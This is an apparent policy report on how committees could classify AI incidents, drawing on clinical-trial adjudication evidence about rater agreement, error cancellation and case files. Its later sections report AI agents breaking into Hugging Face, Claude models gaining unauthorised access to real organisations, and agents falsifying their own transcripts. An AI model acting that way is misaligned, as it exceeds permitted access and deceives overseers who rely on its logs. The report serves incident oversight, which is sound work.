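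RECORD, a trial of another diabetes drug, rosiglitazone, shows how much such a convention can matter. The FDA required a new review of the trial's deaths, heart attacks and strokes, which Duke carried out. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports that the original committee and Duke's gave the same cause for 199 of the 251 deaths that both had classified, or 79%. In 17 of the 52 disagreements, the original committee had attributed the death to cancer, but Duke's adjudicators labelled the cause unknown because people with cancer also die of other things and the files often had a long gap before the death. The trial's rules counted deaths from unknown causes as cardiovascular, which is largely why the number of cardiovascular deaths rose from 131 to 184.

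Duke's adjudicators thought they had enough information for 94% of the strokes and 78% of the heart attacks, but for fewer than half of the deaths. In one case, they did not think the file proved that the patient had died. They also classified every event under a newer set of FDA definitions, and all 314 deaths kept the same label. Changing the committee altered far more causes of death than changing the definitions did, although this is a weak test of the definitions because the same committee applied both sets.

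### Cause, preventability and severity

A committee on heart attacks mostly decides whether one happened, while disputes about AI incidents are often about cause, preventability or severity. Doctors answer similar questions when they review drug reactions and deaths in hospital.

In ENOS, a stroke trial, hospital doctors and adjudicators judged whether the treatment had caused each of nearly 1,500 serious medical events. Both used a five-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not". According to *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results*, only one adjudicator assessed each event, and the hospital doctors knew who had received the treatment. That knowledge may explain some of the disagreement.

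Researchers have studied judgements of preventability for longer. *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians read patients' notes and judged whether better care would have avoided a death or injury. One of these, by Hayward and Hofer in 2001, covered 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, which reanalysed the ratings, counts 13 reviewers and 383 reviews. Of the 111 deaths, 49 had only one review and 14 had at least twelve, so the estimate of agreement depends heavily on a few deaths.

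In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, doctors scored each death from 0 to 100 for preventability. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged whether drug reactions had been avoidable. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* describes a hospital committee that reviewed the same records in two rounds, with 19 of them read by different doctors in each round. The table includes the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability for numerical ratings on a scale similar to kappa's.

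| Question | Cases | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Did care injure the patient? | 19 | different doctors in two rounds | kappa 0.66 |
| Was that injury preventable? | about 11 of the 19 | different doctors in two rounds | kappa 0.03 |
| Was the death preventable? (Hayward and Hofer) | 111 | 13 doctors | intraclass correlation 0.34 |
| How preventable was the death, from 0 to 100? | 480 | 13 doctors, four per death | intraclass correlation 0.14 |
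| Was the drug reaction avoidable? | 50 | 6 reviewers | kappa 0.31 |
| Did the treatment cause the event? (ENOS) | nearly 1,500 | hospital doctor and one adjudicator | weighted kappa 0.31 |

The two questions about injuries are the most useful comparison because the same committee answered both from the same records. Agreement was fairly good on whether an injury had occurred but close to chance on whether it was preventable. But the sample is tiny, and the confidence interval for preventability runs from 0 to 0.55. The figure of 0.14 is also hard to interpret because four-fifths of the ratings in that study were zero, and raters who see little difference between cases will have a low correlation even if their scores are usually close.

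Across the studies that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reviewed, kappa for whether a death was preventable ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. Kappa for preventable injuries varied more. It was 0.33 in an Australian study and 0.69 in a Canadian one, even though the review lists both as using a six-point scale with the same cut-off, so agreement depends on more than the question reviewers are asked.

Extra reviewers can compensate for unreliable individual judgments. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has this reliability:

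reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single review has a reliability of 0.35, averaging two reviews raises it to 0.52, eight to 0.81 and seventeen to 0.90. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues likewise estimate that a case would need 8 to 17 reviews before a hospital could confidently impose sanctions or change its procedures. The usual pair of adjudicators would fall well short of that. The calculation also assumes that reviewers make independent errors, which is doubtful when they all read the same case file.

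How well adjudicators agree on severity depends on what separates the grades. The COVID-19 adjudicators had a kappa of 0.95 for critical illness, which hospital records usually show clearly, for example through time in intensive care. In GLASSY, hospitals and the committee graded bleeding on a five-type scale. Gwet's coefficient for their agreement was 0.60 for fatal bleeding but only 0.10 for type 2, which some trials count as major bleeding and others do not. Agreement was therefore weakest close to where a trial might set a severity threshold.

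### What makes a case hard to classify

Reviewers show some of their lowest agreement on questions about what would have happened otherwise, probably because they can't check the answers against any record. A blood test can show damage to the heart, but nobody can observe how the patient would have fared with better care. Each reviewer has to imagine that care, and one may picture an ideal hospital while another pictures a typical one on an ordinary night.

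Adjudicators also disagree when evidence is missing, because they fill the gap with their own assumptions, as the two RECORD committees did with cancer patients. Godolphin and colleagues report that in a stroke trial called REVASCAT, hospital staff and adjudicators gave the same disability score 63% of the time when the adjudicators used phone recordings and 87% when they used video. Seeing the patient probably helped, though the two sets of recordings may have differed in other ways.

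Experts can disagree even when they use the same definition, as TECOS and GLASSY show. When PURSUIT's cardiologists reviewed 540 heart attacks that only the committee had identified, they concluded that only some clinicians would agree with the diagnosis in 98 of them. The enzyme readings in those cases met the definition but were unreliable or conflicted with the symptoms and the ECG, so someone still had to decide whether to trust them.

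An overall kappa can hide disagreement about rare categories. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, pairs of reviewers assessed 2,064 consultations with family doctors in England, with a kappa of 0.63. At least one reviewer saw a missed diagnosis in 207 consultations, but both saw one in only 35 of these. Most of the agreement came from consultations where neither reviewer saw a missed diagnosis. After the reviewers discussed the cases together, they agreed on 89 of the 105 that at least one of them still flagged. Discussion produced consensus, but that doesn't show whether the cases they dropped were false alarms.

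### Where AI incidents would fall

The placement below is an inference from the medical figures and the few AI figures available. Nobody has tested it on contested AI incidents.

| Question about an AI incident | Closest evidence | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did a recorded event occur, such as a death or the deletion of a database? | COVID-19 infection; stroke in the stroke trials | High |
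| Which technical component failed? | Causes of AI service failures | High if the logs are complete |
| Was it a cyberattack, a loss of control or a failed test? | Heart failure in TECOS | Moderate |
| How severe was a physical or financial harm? | Critical COVID-19; grades of bleeding | High for extreme cases, low near a threshold |
| How severe was the distress or loss of rights? | MIT's severity ratings | Low |
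| Did a chatbot's advice cause a user's self-harm? | Causes of medical events in ENOS | Low |
| Would a reasonable safeguard have prevented the harm? | Preventable deaths | Low |

Agreement on near misses would probably be low too, because the label depends on what could have happened. Suppose an AI agent drafts a payment to a fraudster and an employee cancels it. One adjudicator may call this a near miss, while another may assume that the bank would have blocked the payment anyway. This fits the child-safety incidents that Jiao and colleagues classified, where agreement was lower on the plausible worst case than on the category of harm.

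AI incidents are easier to adjudicate than hospital deaths in one respect, because investigators can sometimes rerun the system. If a company claims that a content filter would have made no difference, an engineer can switch the filter on and submit the same prompts a hundred times. This would give adjudicators evidence on a question that doctors can only argue about. The test works only if the company has kept the model version, its settings and the full conversation, and it cannot show what the user would have done after receiving a different answer.

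## What adjudication changed in clinical trials and what that implies for AI incidents

Hospitals and adjudication committees classify many events differently, but replacing the hospitals' labels with the committee's rarely changes a trial's result. This is the main argument against paying for a committee. It applies to AI incidents only when people use the labels as a trial does, to compare two groups whose labels contain similar errors.

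### Trial results with and without a committee

The largest comparison is *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a Cochrane review of 47 clinical trials with 275,078 patients. In each trial, assessors at the hospital and a committee both judged the same subjective outcome. The reviewers calculated the treatment's effect from each set of judgements as an odds ratio, the odds of an event in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group. They then divided the hospital's odds ratio by the committee's. A result of 1 means both sets of judgements gave the same effect, and a result below 1 means the hospital's judgements made the new treatment look better. The average was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

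That average could hide bias in trials where the hospital assessors knew who had received the new treatment, so the reviewers also split the trials into three groups:

| Did hospital assessors know the treatment? | Who identified events for the committee? | Trials | Hospital odds ratio ÷ committee odds ratio |
|---|---|---:|---|
| No | Not separated | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Yes | The hospital assessors | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
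| Yes | Someone independent of them | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |

If the committee's labels give an odds ratio of 0.80, a result of 0.76 in the last column means the hospital's labels gave about 0.61, a much larger benefit. Doctors who believe in a new treatment would be expected to bias the labels in this direction. A result of 1.11 means the hospital's labels gave about 0.89, a smaller benefit. The three groups differ by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03), but one contains only two trials and every confidence interval includes 1. Cochrane's reviewers conclude that committees may matter most when hospital assessors know which treatment a patient received and could easily misclassify events.

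The ten trials in the middle row are also a weaker test than they appear. If a committee sees only the events a hospital reported, comparing its labels with the hospital's will not reveal any bias in which events the hospital left out.

Reviews of particular diseases mostly agree with Cochrane. Godolphin and colleagues report a pooled ratio of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10) for 14 stroke trials. They found no sign that blinding made a difference, but hospital staff knew which treatment patients received in only six of the trials they examined. Pogue, Walter and Yusuf found no effect of adjudication on the conclusions of heart and circulation trials run by one coordinating centre, but few of those trials were unblinded.

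In the seven heart failure trials that Wandel and colleagues analysed, hospital labels and adjudicated labels gave similar estimates of the treatment effect on the combined outcome of cardiovascular death or admission for heart failure. The estimates agreed less closely for admissions alone. Hospital labels included more admissions, which reduced the variance of the estimated effect on admissions by a median of 24%, but they increased the variance by 11% for cardiovascular deaths. All seven trials were double-blind, and one drug company sponsored them all and employed several of the analysts.

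ADVANCE, a trial in 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes, tested the effect of blinding more directly because it compared two treatments in the same patients. Hospital doctors did not know who was taking the blood pressure drugs and who a placebo, but they did know whose blood glucose they were controlling intensively. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) reports that hospitals recorded a main outcome in 2,443 patients. The adjudication committee confirmed 2,077 of these and added 48. The blood pressure drugs reduced risk by 8% under the hospitals' labels and 9% under the committee's. Intensive glucose control reduced it by 8% and 10% respectively, so the doctors who knew the treatment did not exaggerate its benefit.

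Hata and colleagues point out that ADVANCE's main outcomes were fairly easy to diagnose and that its hospitals were centres of excellence. They cite PURSUIT, whose patients already had acute heart disease, as a trial where adjudication did matter, because the estimate of the drug's effect differed importantly depending on whether the hospitals or the committee classified the heart attacks.

In the POINT trial, the adjudication committee changed many labels but barely changed the result. The trial gave 4,881 patients with a minor stroke or a brief stroke-like attack aspirin with either clopidogrel or a placebo. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) reports that hospitals counted 129 patients with a major event on clopidogrel and 170 on placebo, while the committee counted 121 and 160. Because the committee removed similar numbers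 from the two groups (a net 8 and 10 patients), the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups, was 0.76 with the hospitals' labels and 0.75 with the committee's.

Adjudication can be expensive for how little it changes. Godolphin and colleagues put its total cost in nine stroke trials at between about £2,700 and £136,000, averaging about £2,300 for each outcome the committee corrected. Eikelboom and Yusuf (2023) argue against it in *Event Adjudication Is Unnecessary in Blinded Trials and May Be Detrimental*.

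### Two borderline results

PARAGON-HF is the clearest case in which the choice of labels decided whether a trial succeeded. It compared the drug combination sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone in patients whose hearts still pumped out a normal or nearly normal share of their blood with each beat. The main outcome combined cardiovascular deaths with all admissions for heart failure, including repeat admissions. FDA (2020) gave the results for 4,796 patients in a briefing for its outside advisers:

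| Source of the labels | Events on sacubitril/valsartan | Events on valsartan | Rate ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Committee | 894 | 1,009 | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) | 0.059 |
| Committee, plus a second review of rejected admissions | about 998 | about 1,133 | 0.87 (0.75 to 0.997) | 0.045 |
| Hospitals | 1,064 | 1,241 | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.97) | 0.014 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drugs work equally well. Under the trial's rules it had to be below 0.048, so the trial failed with the committee's labels but would have passed with the hospitals' labels. The estimated benefit was similar with both sets of labels, but the hospitals' labels mainly added events, which narrowed the confidence interval and lowered the p-value.

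Following its charter, the committee favoured specificity over sensitivity, so it was strict about what counted as an admission for heart failure. Wandel and colleagues report that nearly 92% of its rejections were due to inadequate documents.

At the FDA's request, three heart failure experts reviewed the rejected admissions without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Each expert gave every case a probability of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of being a real heart failure event, and statisticians averaged the three answers. The statisticians then created 1,000 versions of the trial's data and combined the results. A case with an average of 75% counted as an event in about 750 of those versions. This restored about 228 of the 562 rejected admissions, or four in ten. All three experts were certain that 17 of the 562 were real and that 95 were not. The other 450, which the original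 committee had recorded simply as "no", had averages between 0% and 100%.

The second review has two weaknesses as evidence for the drug. It could only add events, because the experts did not re-examine the admissions the committee had confirmed, and the FDA requested it after the trial had narrowly failed. The FDA's advisers still voted 12 to 1 that the data supported using the drug in these patients, according to the drug's manufacturer, Novartis (2020). In the briefing, FDA staff questioned the value of adjudication in blinded trials with expert investigators. They also argued that yes-or-no verdicts waste information, and suggested giving uncertain events partial weight.

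CHARM-Preserved, an earlier trial of the drug candesartan in 3,023 patients with a similar form of heart failure, also had a result close to the threshold for statistical significance. The original report, *Effects of candesartan in patients with chronic heart failure* (2003), gives a hazard ratio of 0.89 (p = 0.118) for cardiovascular death or admission for heart failure, and a p-value of 0.017 for admissions alone. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Candesartan in Heart Failure—Preserved* (2014), the p-value of 0.017 was based on the hospitals' labels. As part of the adjudicated main outcome, admissions had a p-value of 0.072.

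In *Analysing recurrent hospitalisations in heart failure* (2014), Rogers, Pocock and colleagues repeated the main analysis with the hospitals' labels and obtained a hazard ratio of 0.86 and a p-value of 0.050. The original report had obtained almost the same result (0.86 and 0.051) with the committee's labels by adjusting for differences between patients at the start of the trial. This routine adjustment moved the result about as far as changing the labels did. A result this close to the threshold for statistical significance can depend on many decisions besides adjudication.

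### Why errors can cancel

Consider a trial with 1,000 patients in each group. There are 100 true events in the comparison group and 80 in the treated group, so the true ratio is 0.80. The number of events that assessors count in each group is:

labelled events = sensitivity × true events + (1 − specificity) × patients without an event

| Accuracy of the labels | Comparison group | Treated group | Ratio |
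|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 85% sensitivity, perfect specificity | 85 | 68 | 0.80 |
| 85% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 103 | 86.4 | 0.84 |
| Perfect specificity, but sensitivity of 85% in the comparison group and 75% in the treated group | 85 | 60 | 0.71 |

If assessors miss 15% of events in both groups, the ratio between the groups stays at 0.80. The trial loses some precision because it has fewer events, which is roughly what happened in PARAGON-HF. A specificity of 98% adds about 18 false events to each group, which makes the groups look more alike and the treatment look slightly less effective than it is.

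In the last row, assessors miss more events among treated patients, so the treatment appears to work better than it does. This can happen when doctors know who received the treatment. By contrast, *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (2017) describes equal error rates in the two groups as typical when assessors are blinded.

Godolphin and colleagues summarise simulations of how much error a trial can tolerate. When the errors favoured one group, misclassifying about 2% to 6% of participants was enough to change the results of real stroke trials with a yes-or-no outcome. When the errors were equal between groups, assessors in a simulated trial of 5,000 patients had to misclassify 64.9% of events before the result changed. They add that no study of an actual stroke trial has found bias large enough to alter the trial's conclusions.

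### When each label matters

With 85% sensitivity and 98% specificity, assessors counted 103 events in the comparison group, close to the true total of 100. But they missed 15 real events and added 18 false ones, so 33 patients were mislabelled. As with the two committees' disagreements in TECOS, offsetting errors matter little to a drug trial, but they can matter a great deal when a legal duty depends on a single label.

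Suppose those 1,000 patients were 1,000 AI incidents, and companies had to notify a regulator of any labeled "serious". Companies would fail to report 15 incidents they should have reported and would report 18 unnecessarily. The unnecessary reports would not help anyone harmed in the 15 unreported incidents.

Classification errors can also distort simple counts. The total of 103 is nearly right only because the misses and false alarms happen to be similar in number. With perfect specificity, the count would be 85, and a regulator would underestimate the number of serious incidents by 15%. In a trial, missing 15% of events in both groups leaves the ratio between them unchanged, but a single count has no second group to offset the error.

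The Cochrane result therefore provides little evidence either way on whether a committee would improve the labels on individual AI incidents. That depends on whether the committee's labels are right more often than those of the people who report incidents, and the medical evidence on this is mixed. Later deaths in PURSUIT suggested that the committee had found medically important heart attacks that hospitals had missed. But in the heart failure trials, patients whose admissions the committees rejected later died at much the same rate as those whose admissions they confirmed. The second review in PARAGON-HF also suggests that a strict committee can discard many real events.

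Requiring strict documentation could do more harm with AI incidents than in clinical trials. In PARAGON-HF, hospital admissions with missing paperwork were left out of the count in both treatment groups, so neither drug gained much of an advantage. But an AI developer often holds the logs of its own system, so if a committee treats a poorly documented incident as no incident, the developer can improve its record by keeping worse logs.

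Even so, AI incidents have most of the features that make adjudication worthwhile in medicine. Khan, Usman and colleagues (2023), in *Endpoint adjudication in cardiovascular clinical trials*, consider it more valuable when outcomes are nuanced, data are incomplete, assessors vary widely and the treatment is not concealed. They also suggest a cheaper approach, in which a committee checks a small share of events and reviews more if it finds inconsistencies. This could work for estimating how many serious incidents occur, but it would be less suitable for legal duties because most incidents would keep the developer's label.

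### Comparing developers or years

Some uses of incident labels do resemble a trial. A regulator might want to know whether one developer has more serious incidents than another, or whether serious incidents have become less common since last year. If the labels miss the same share of incidents on both sides, the comparison can be right even when both counts are too low. With no false alarms, the relationship is:

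observed ratio = true ratio × (sensitivity for B / sensitivity for A)

Suppose developers A and B each have 100 serious incidents, and A's staff recognise 90 of theirs while B's recognise 60. B then appears to have a third fewer serious incidents than A. There is little reason to expect companies that classify their own incidents to recognise the same share of serious ones, because they differ in their monitoring, their definitions and their willingness to call something serious.

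Comparisons between years have the same problem. If the true number of serious incidents falls from 200 to 150 while better monitoring raises the share that companies recognise from 50% to 80%, the recorded number rises from 100 to 120. A regulator relying on the count would conclude that safety had got worse, even though serious incidents had fallen by a quarter.

Having one committee classify every company's incidents would remove some of these differences, but the committee could still miss more of one company's incidents than another's. Suppose it recognises 95% of serious physical harms but only 50% of serious psychological harms. Company A makes delivery robots and has 80 serious physical harms and 20 serious psychological ones. Company B runs a companion chatbot and has 20 physical and 80 psychological. The committee would count 86 serious incidents for A and 59 for B, even though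 each company had 100 and the committee applied the same rules to both. Comparing the companies' physical and psychological harms separately would avoid this particular error.

False alarms could also make a company look worse for reporting more. Two companies might each submit 50 serious incidents, while one also submits 450 minor ones and the other 4,950. If the committee recognises every serious incident but mislabels 2% of minor ones as serious (a specificity of 98%), it will add about 9 false alarms to the first company's count and 99 to the second's. The company that reports more openly would then appear to have about 149 serious incidents, and the other about 59.

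Randomisation protects a drug trial against many such differences, because chance decides which patients receive which treatment. An AI company could similarly assign users at random to an old or a new version of a safeguard, record the same information about both, and hide the version from the people who classify the incidents. The company might then learn from even mediocre labels which version led to less harm. Companies cannot randomise incidents that have already happened, but a committee could classify old and new case files together, in mixed order and with the dates removed. This would stop its standards from drifting between the two years, though it could not recover incidents that nobody recorded at the time.

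## Selecting the incidents and assembling the case file

A committee that reviews only reported incidents can remove false alarms, but it cannot find anything the reporters missed. Suppose a company has 100 serious incidents, and its staff report 60 of them along with 40 minor ones. A perfect committee would reject the 40 and confirm the 60, leaving sensitivity at 60%. A committee that recognised 90% of the serious incidents it saw would lower sensitivity to 54%, because each incident has to pass two tests:

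final sensitivity = share of serious incidents reported × share of those the committee recognises

### Finding incidents that nobody reported

Trials reduce this problem by searching their own records for unreported events, as PURSUIT and GLASSY did. Broad triggers, such as the raised enzymes used in PURSUIT, catch more of these events but add to the committee's workload, since most of the suspected heart attacks that PURSUIT's committee reviewed were not confirmed.

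Triggers for AI incidents could work the same way if they describe signs a clerk can check, such as an agent reaching a network outside its task or a user being injured after following a chatbot's advice. They should not depend on whether the event was serious, because the committee decides that.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, because a configuration error had left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

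The search missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering files for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Four incidents are too few to show that the scan was thorough. A scan that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not help much, because serious incidents are rare. Even if 10,000 sampled transcripts were all clean, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or about 140,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first pass did not flag. Outsiders could test the scan better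 by planting staged incidents in the records and counting how many it finds.

Human reports should also supplement automated searches. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Developers may be unable to detect harms spread thinly across many users unless those users complain.

### Who may refer a case

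*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes systems that take reports from companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident. A committee should accept reports from the same range of sources, because different groups have discovered different incidents. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it five days before OpenAI said that OpenAI's agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, reported another incident from its own tests of a Claude model (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

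Developers often know the most about an incident but may be slow to report it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

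Regulators can refer the incidents that companies must report by law, but some important incidents don't have to be reported. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

Researchers and database editors can refer cases that companies and regulators overlook, although they may have little more than a news article as evidence. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues separately listed 52 leads that lacked a retrievable source and excluded them from all their statistics. A committee could likewise hold a referral with little evidence open, neither counting nor rejecting it until more evidence arrives.

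### All incidents or only disputed ones

A committee that receives a few dozen referrals a year can judge them all. If it receives thousands, it may be tempted to judge only the disputed ones. That settles the disputes but distorts any later count, because the number of disputes depends partly on how closely outsiders are watching.

Suppose companies A and B each have 100 serious incidents but label only 60 of them as serious. A runs a popular chatbot that many researchers study, and outsiders dispute 20 of its 40 wrong labels. B sells software to banks, and outsiders dispute only 4 of its 40. Even if the committee decides every dispute correctly, A's count rises to 80 and B's to 64, so A appears to have 25% more serious incidents than B.

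The distortion can also run the other way if a public database assigns the first label and companies challenge only the labels that make them look bad. The committee will then correct errors that overstate severity and leave those that understate it.

Adding a random sample of undisputed incidents allows the committee to estimate the total:

estimated serious incidents = serious disputed incidents + (undisputed incidents / number sampled) × serious incidents in the sample

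For example, a register might hold 1,000 incidents, of which 100 are disputed. The committee judges all 100 and finds 50 serious. It also judges a sample of 90 of the 900 undisputed incidents and finds 9 serious. Each sampled incident represents ten undisputed ones, so those 9 represent an estimated 90 serious incidents, and the estimated total is 50 + 90 = 140. Because the sample is small, the true total could plausibly be from about 100 to 210. Comparing companies would require a large enough sample from each.

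The estimate covers only incidents in the register. Registers built from several sources often contain duplicates. Kumar and colleagues warn against using this overlap in their own registry to estimate how many incidents every source missed, because they did not sample their sources at random.

### What counts as one incident

Anthropic's first report counted six test runs as three incidents because four of the runs had attacked the same organisation. The later discovery raised the total to seven runs and four incidents. Someone counting by cause might call all seven runs a single incident, since the same partner had built every test and a misconfiguration had left each one connected to the internet. The choice of unit matters even more for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved about 700 agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*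 (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Kumar and colleagues count a coordinated campaign as one record, however many victims or malicious files it involves. They list a vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it as separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about realised harm. They also save every decision to merge reports so that others can check the count. The rules below, which nobody has tested, extend this approach to the cases above.

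| Situation | Count as | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents act together | One incident | Number of agents |
| One action harms many victims | One incident | Each victim and the harm done |
| Separate runs hit the same target through the same fault | One incident | Number of runs |
| The same fault harms different people on separate occasions | One incident per occasion, with a shared fault number | Total number of occasions |
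| A fault causes harm again after the developer knew of it | A new incident | When the developer learned of the fault |

Under these rules, a chatbot that gives harmful advice in a thousand conversations could produce a thousand incidents that share one fault number. The committee could examine the fault once and judge a random sample of the conversations for harm. Publishing the number of faults alongside the number of incidents would show whether a high incident count came from one widespread problem or many separate ones.

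The committee's staff also need to decide when an incident began and ended. OpenAI set 26 June to 13 July 2026 as the period for METR's investigation. But its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Including those events could make the incident look more severe. A developer should be able to propose dates, but the staff should set them and list any related events they leave out.

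### The minimum case file

A committee needs the same basic evidence for every incident, even if some of it turns out to be unavailable.

| Item | Minimum contents |
|---|---|
| Timeline | When the behaviour began, when someone detected it, when it stopped and when the harm ended |
| Logs | Inputs, outputs, actions, any recorded reasoning, the model version and its settings |
| Instructions | The developer's and user's instructions, and any requests from other agents |
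| Permissions | What the system was supposed to be able to reach, what it could actually reach, and which safeguards were on |
| Effects on third parties | Who was affected, how, and how badly |
| Developer's account | A dated statement, with all later revisions |
| Affected party's account | A dated statement and any supporting records |

Sidhu and colleagues suggest marking details such as dates and the number of people harmed as known, estimated or unknown. They also point out that the European Commission's reporting template includes an "end date" without specifying whether that is when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. These dates could be months apart.

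The file should describe intended and actual permissions separately because they may differ. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. Someone who saw only the intended settings would miss both the configuration error and one reason the model might have misunderstood its task.

Developers may revise their accounts as they learn more. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, partly because Claude often called the real internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic later concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote. When staff reran one model from points in its transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, its behaviour did not change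 meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. A committee that treated the July account as fact could have misjudged the cause.

Adjudicators can use the affected party's account to check the developer's. For example, Hugging Face said it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR found that the transcripts supported this.

### What METR could and could not see

METR's investigation is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn when the developer holds most of the evidence. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

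On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, followed by about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also provided the main message board the agents had used to communicate, which METR could use to check whether the transcripts were complete.

METR drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack. It could trace only 3 of those 15 to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them.

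On the extra visit, METR also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and it found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out others that were harder to detect. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised change is detectable. For AI agents, this has to include changes made by the system under investigation as well as by people.

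METR had far more material than three people could read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered some of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and one of Sol's summaries did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. If a committee's staff use a model to summarise a case file, they should attach the original passages so that adjudicators can check the summary.

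Even with nearly complete transcripts, METR could answer only some of the questions a committee might face:

| Question | Limit on METR's access | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | A small share of messages and activity was missing | A detailed account, but rare events could be missing |
| Why did they do it? | METR could not run the main model, and its training was out of scope | The agents' stated reasoning, but not how training produced the behaviour |
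| How severe was the breach? | The extent of the security compromise was out of scope | No overall assessment of the damage |
| Would better safeguards have prevented it? | The effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope | No full assessment |
| Was it part of a wider pattern? | Similar incidents and most other targets were out of scope | No finding |

Anthropic has since agreed to give METR broader access for an investigation of its own four incidents. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, allows employees to share confidential information, and lasts eight weeks but can be extended. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months. A committee may therefore need to issue a provisional classification and reopen the case when more evidence arrives.

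### When evidence is missing

For each missing item, the case file should state whether it never existed, was lost or was withheld, and who was responsible for keeping it. Adjudicators should be able to request more evidence, as they could in PURSUIT, and to return a verdict of "undetermined". That verdict must remain separate from "not serious", or companies will benefit from keeping poor records.

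When a developer fails to provide its logs, the committee would do better to leave the classification undetermined and say who withheld the evidence. A regulator could then demand the material or impose a penalty. The EU's AI Office, for example, judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Assuming the worst about missing logs might discourage withholding, but it would add guesses to the incident record and could penalise a small company whose supplier controls the data.

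Penalties would be fairer if companies knew in advance what they had to keep. GovAI recommends rules specifying the data that developers must preserve, and pilot programs offering legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

Published counts should give a range that accounts for undetermined cases. If 60 of a company's 200 incidents are serious, 100 are not and 40 are undetermined, the serious share is between 30% and 50%. If the company withheld evidence about more of the incidents, the range would widen, but its upper limit would not fall.

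## Writing the charter and fixing the severity thresholds

Two adjudicators can read the same complete case file and still disagree if they define "serious" differently. A charter gives them a shared definition. It also sets out who sits on the committee, what evidence members see and how they reach a decision. The organisers approve the charter before anyone judges a case.

### What a charter contains

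Most clinical charters cover the topics below. The last column lists what a charter for AI incidents would need to add.

| Topic | In a clinical trial | For AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which suspected events go to the committee | Who may refer an incident, and what counts as one incident |
| Definitions | Criteria for each type of event | Criteria for each category, each severity threshold and near misses |
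| Evidence | Which documents the file must contain | Which logs and accounts it must contain, and when to answer "undetermined" |
| Blinding | Who removes signs of the treatment | Which details could sway adjudicators and are not needed |
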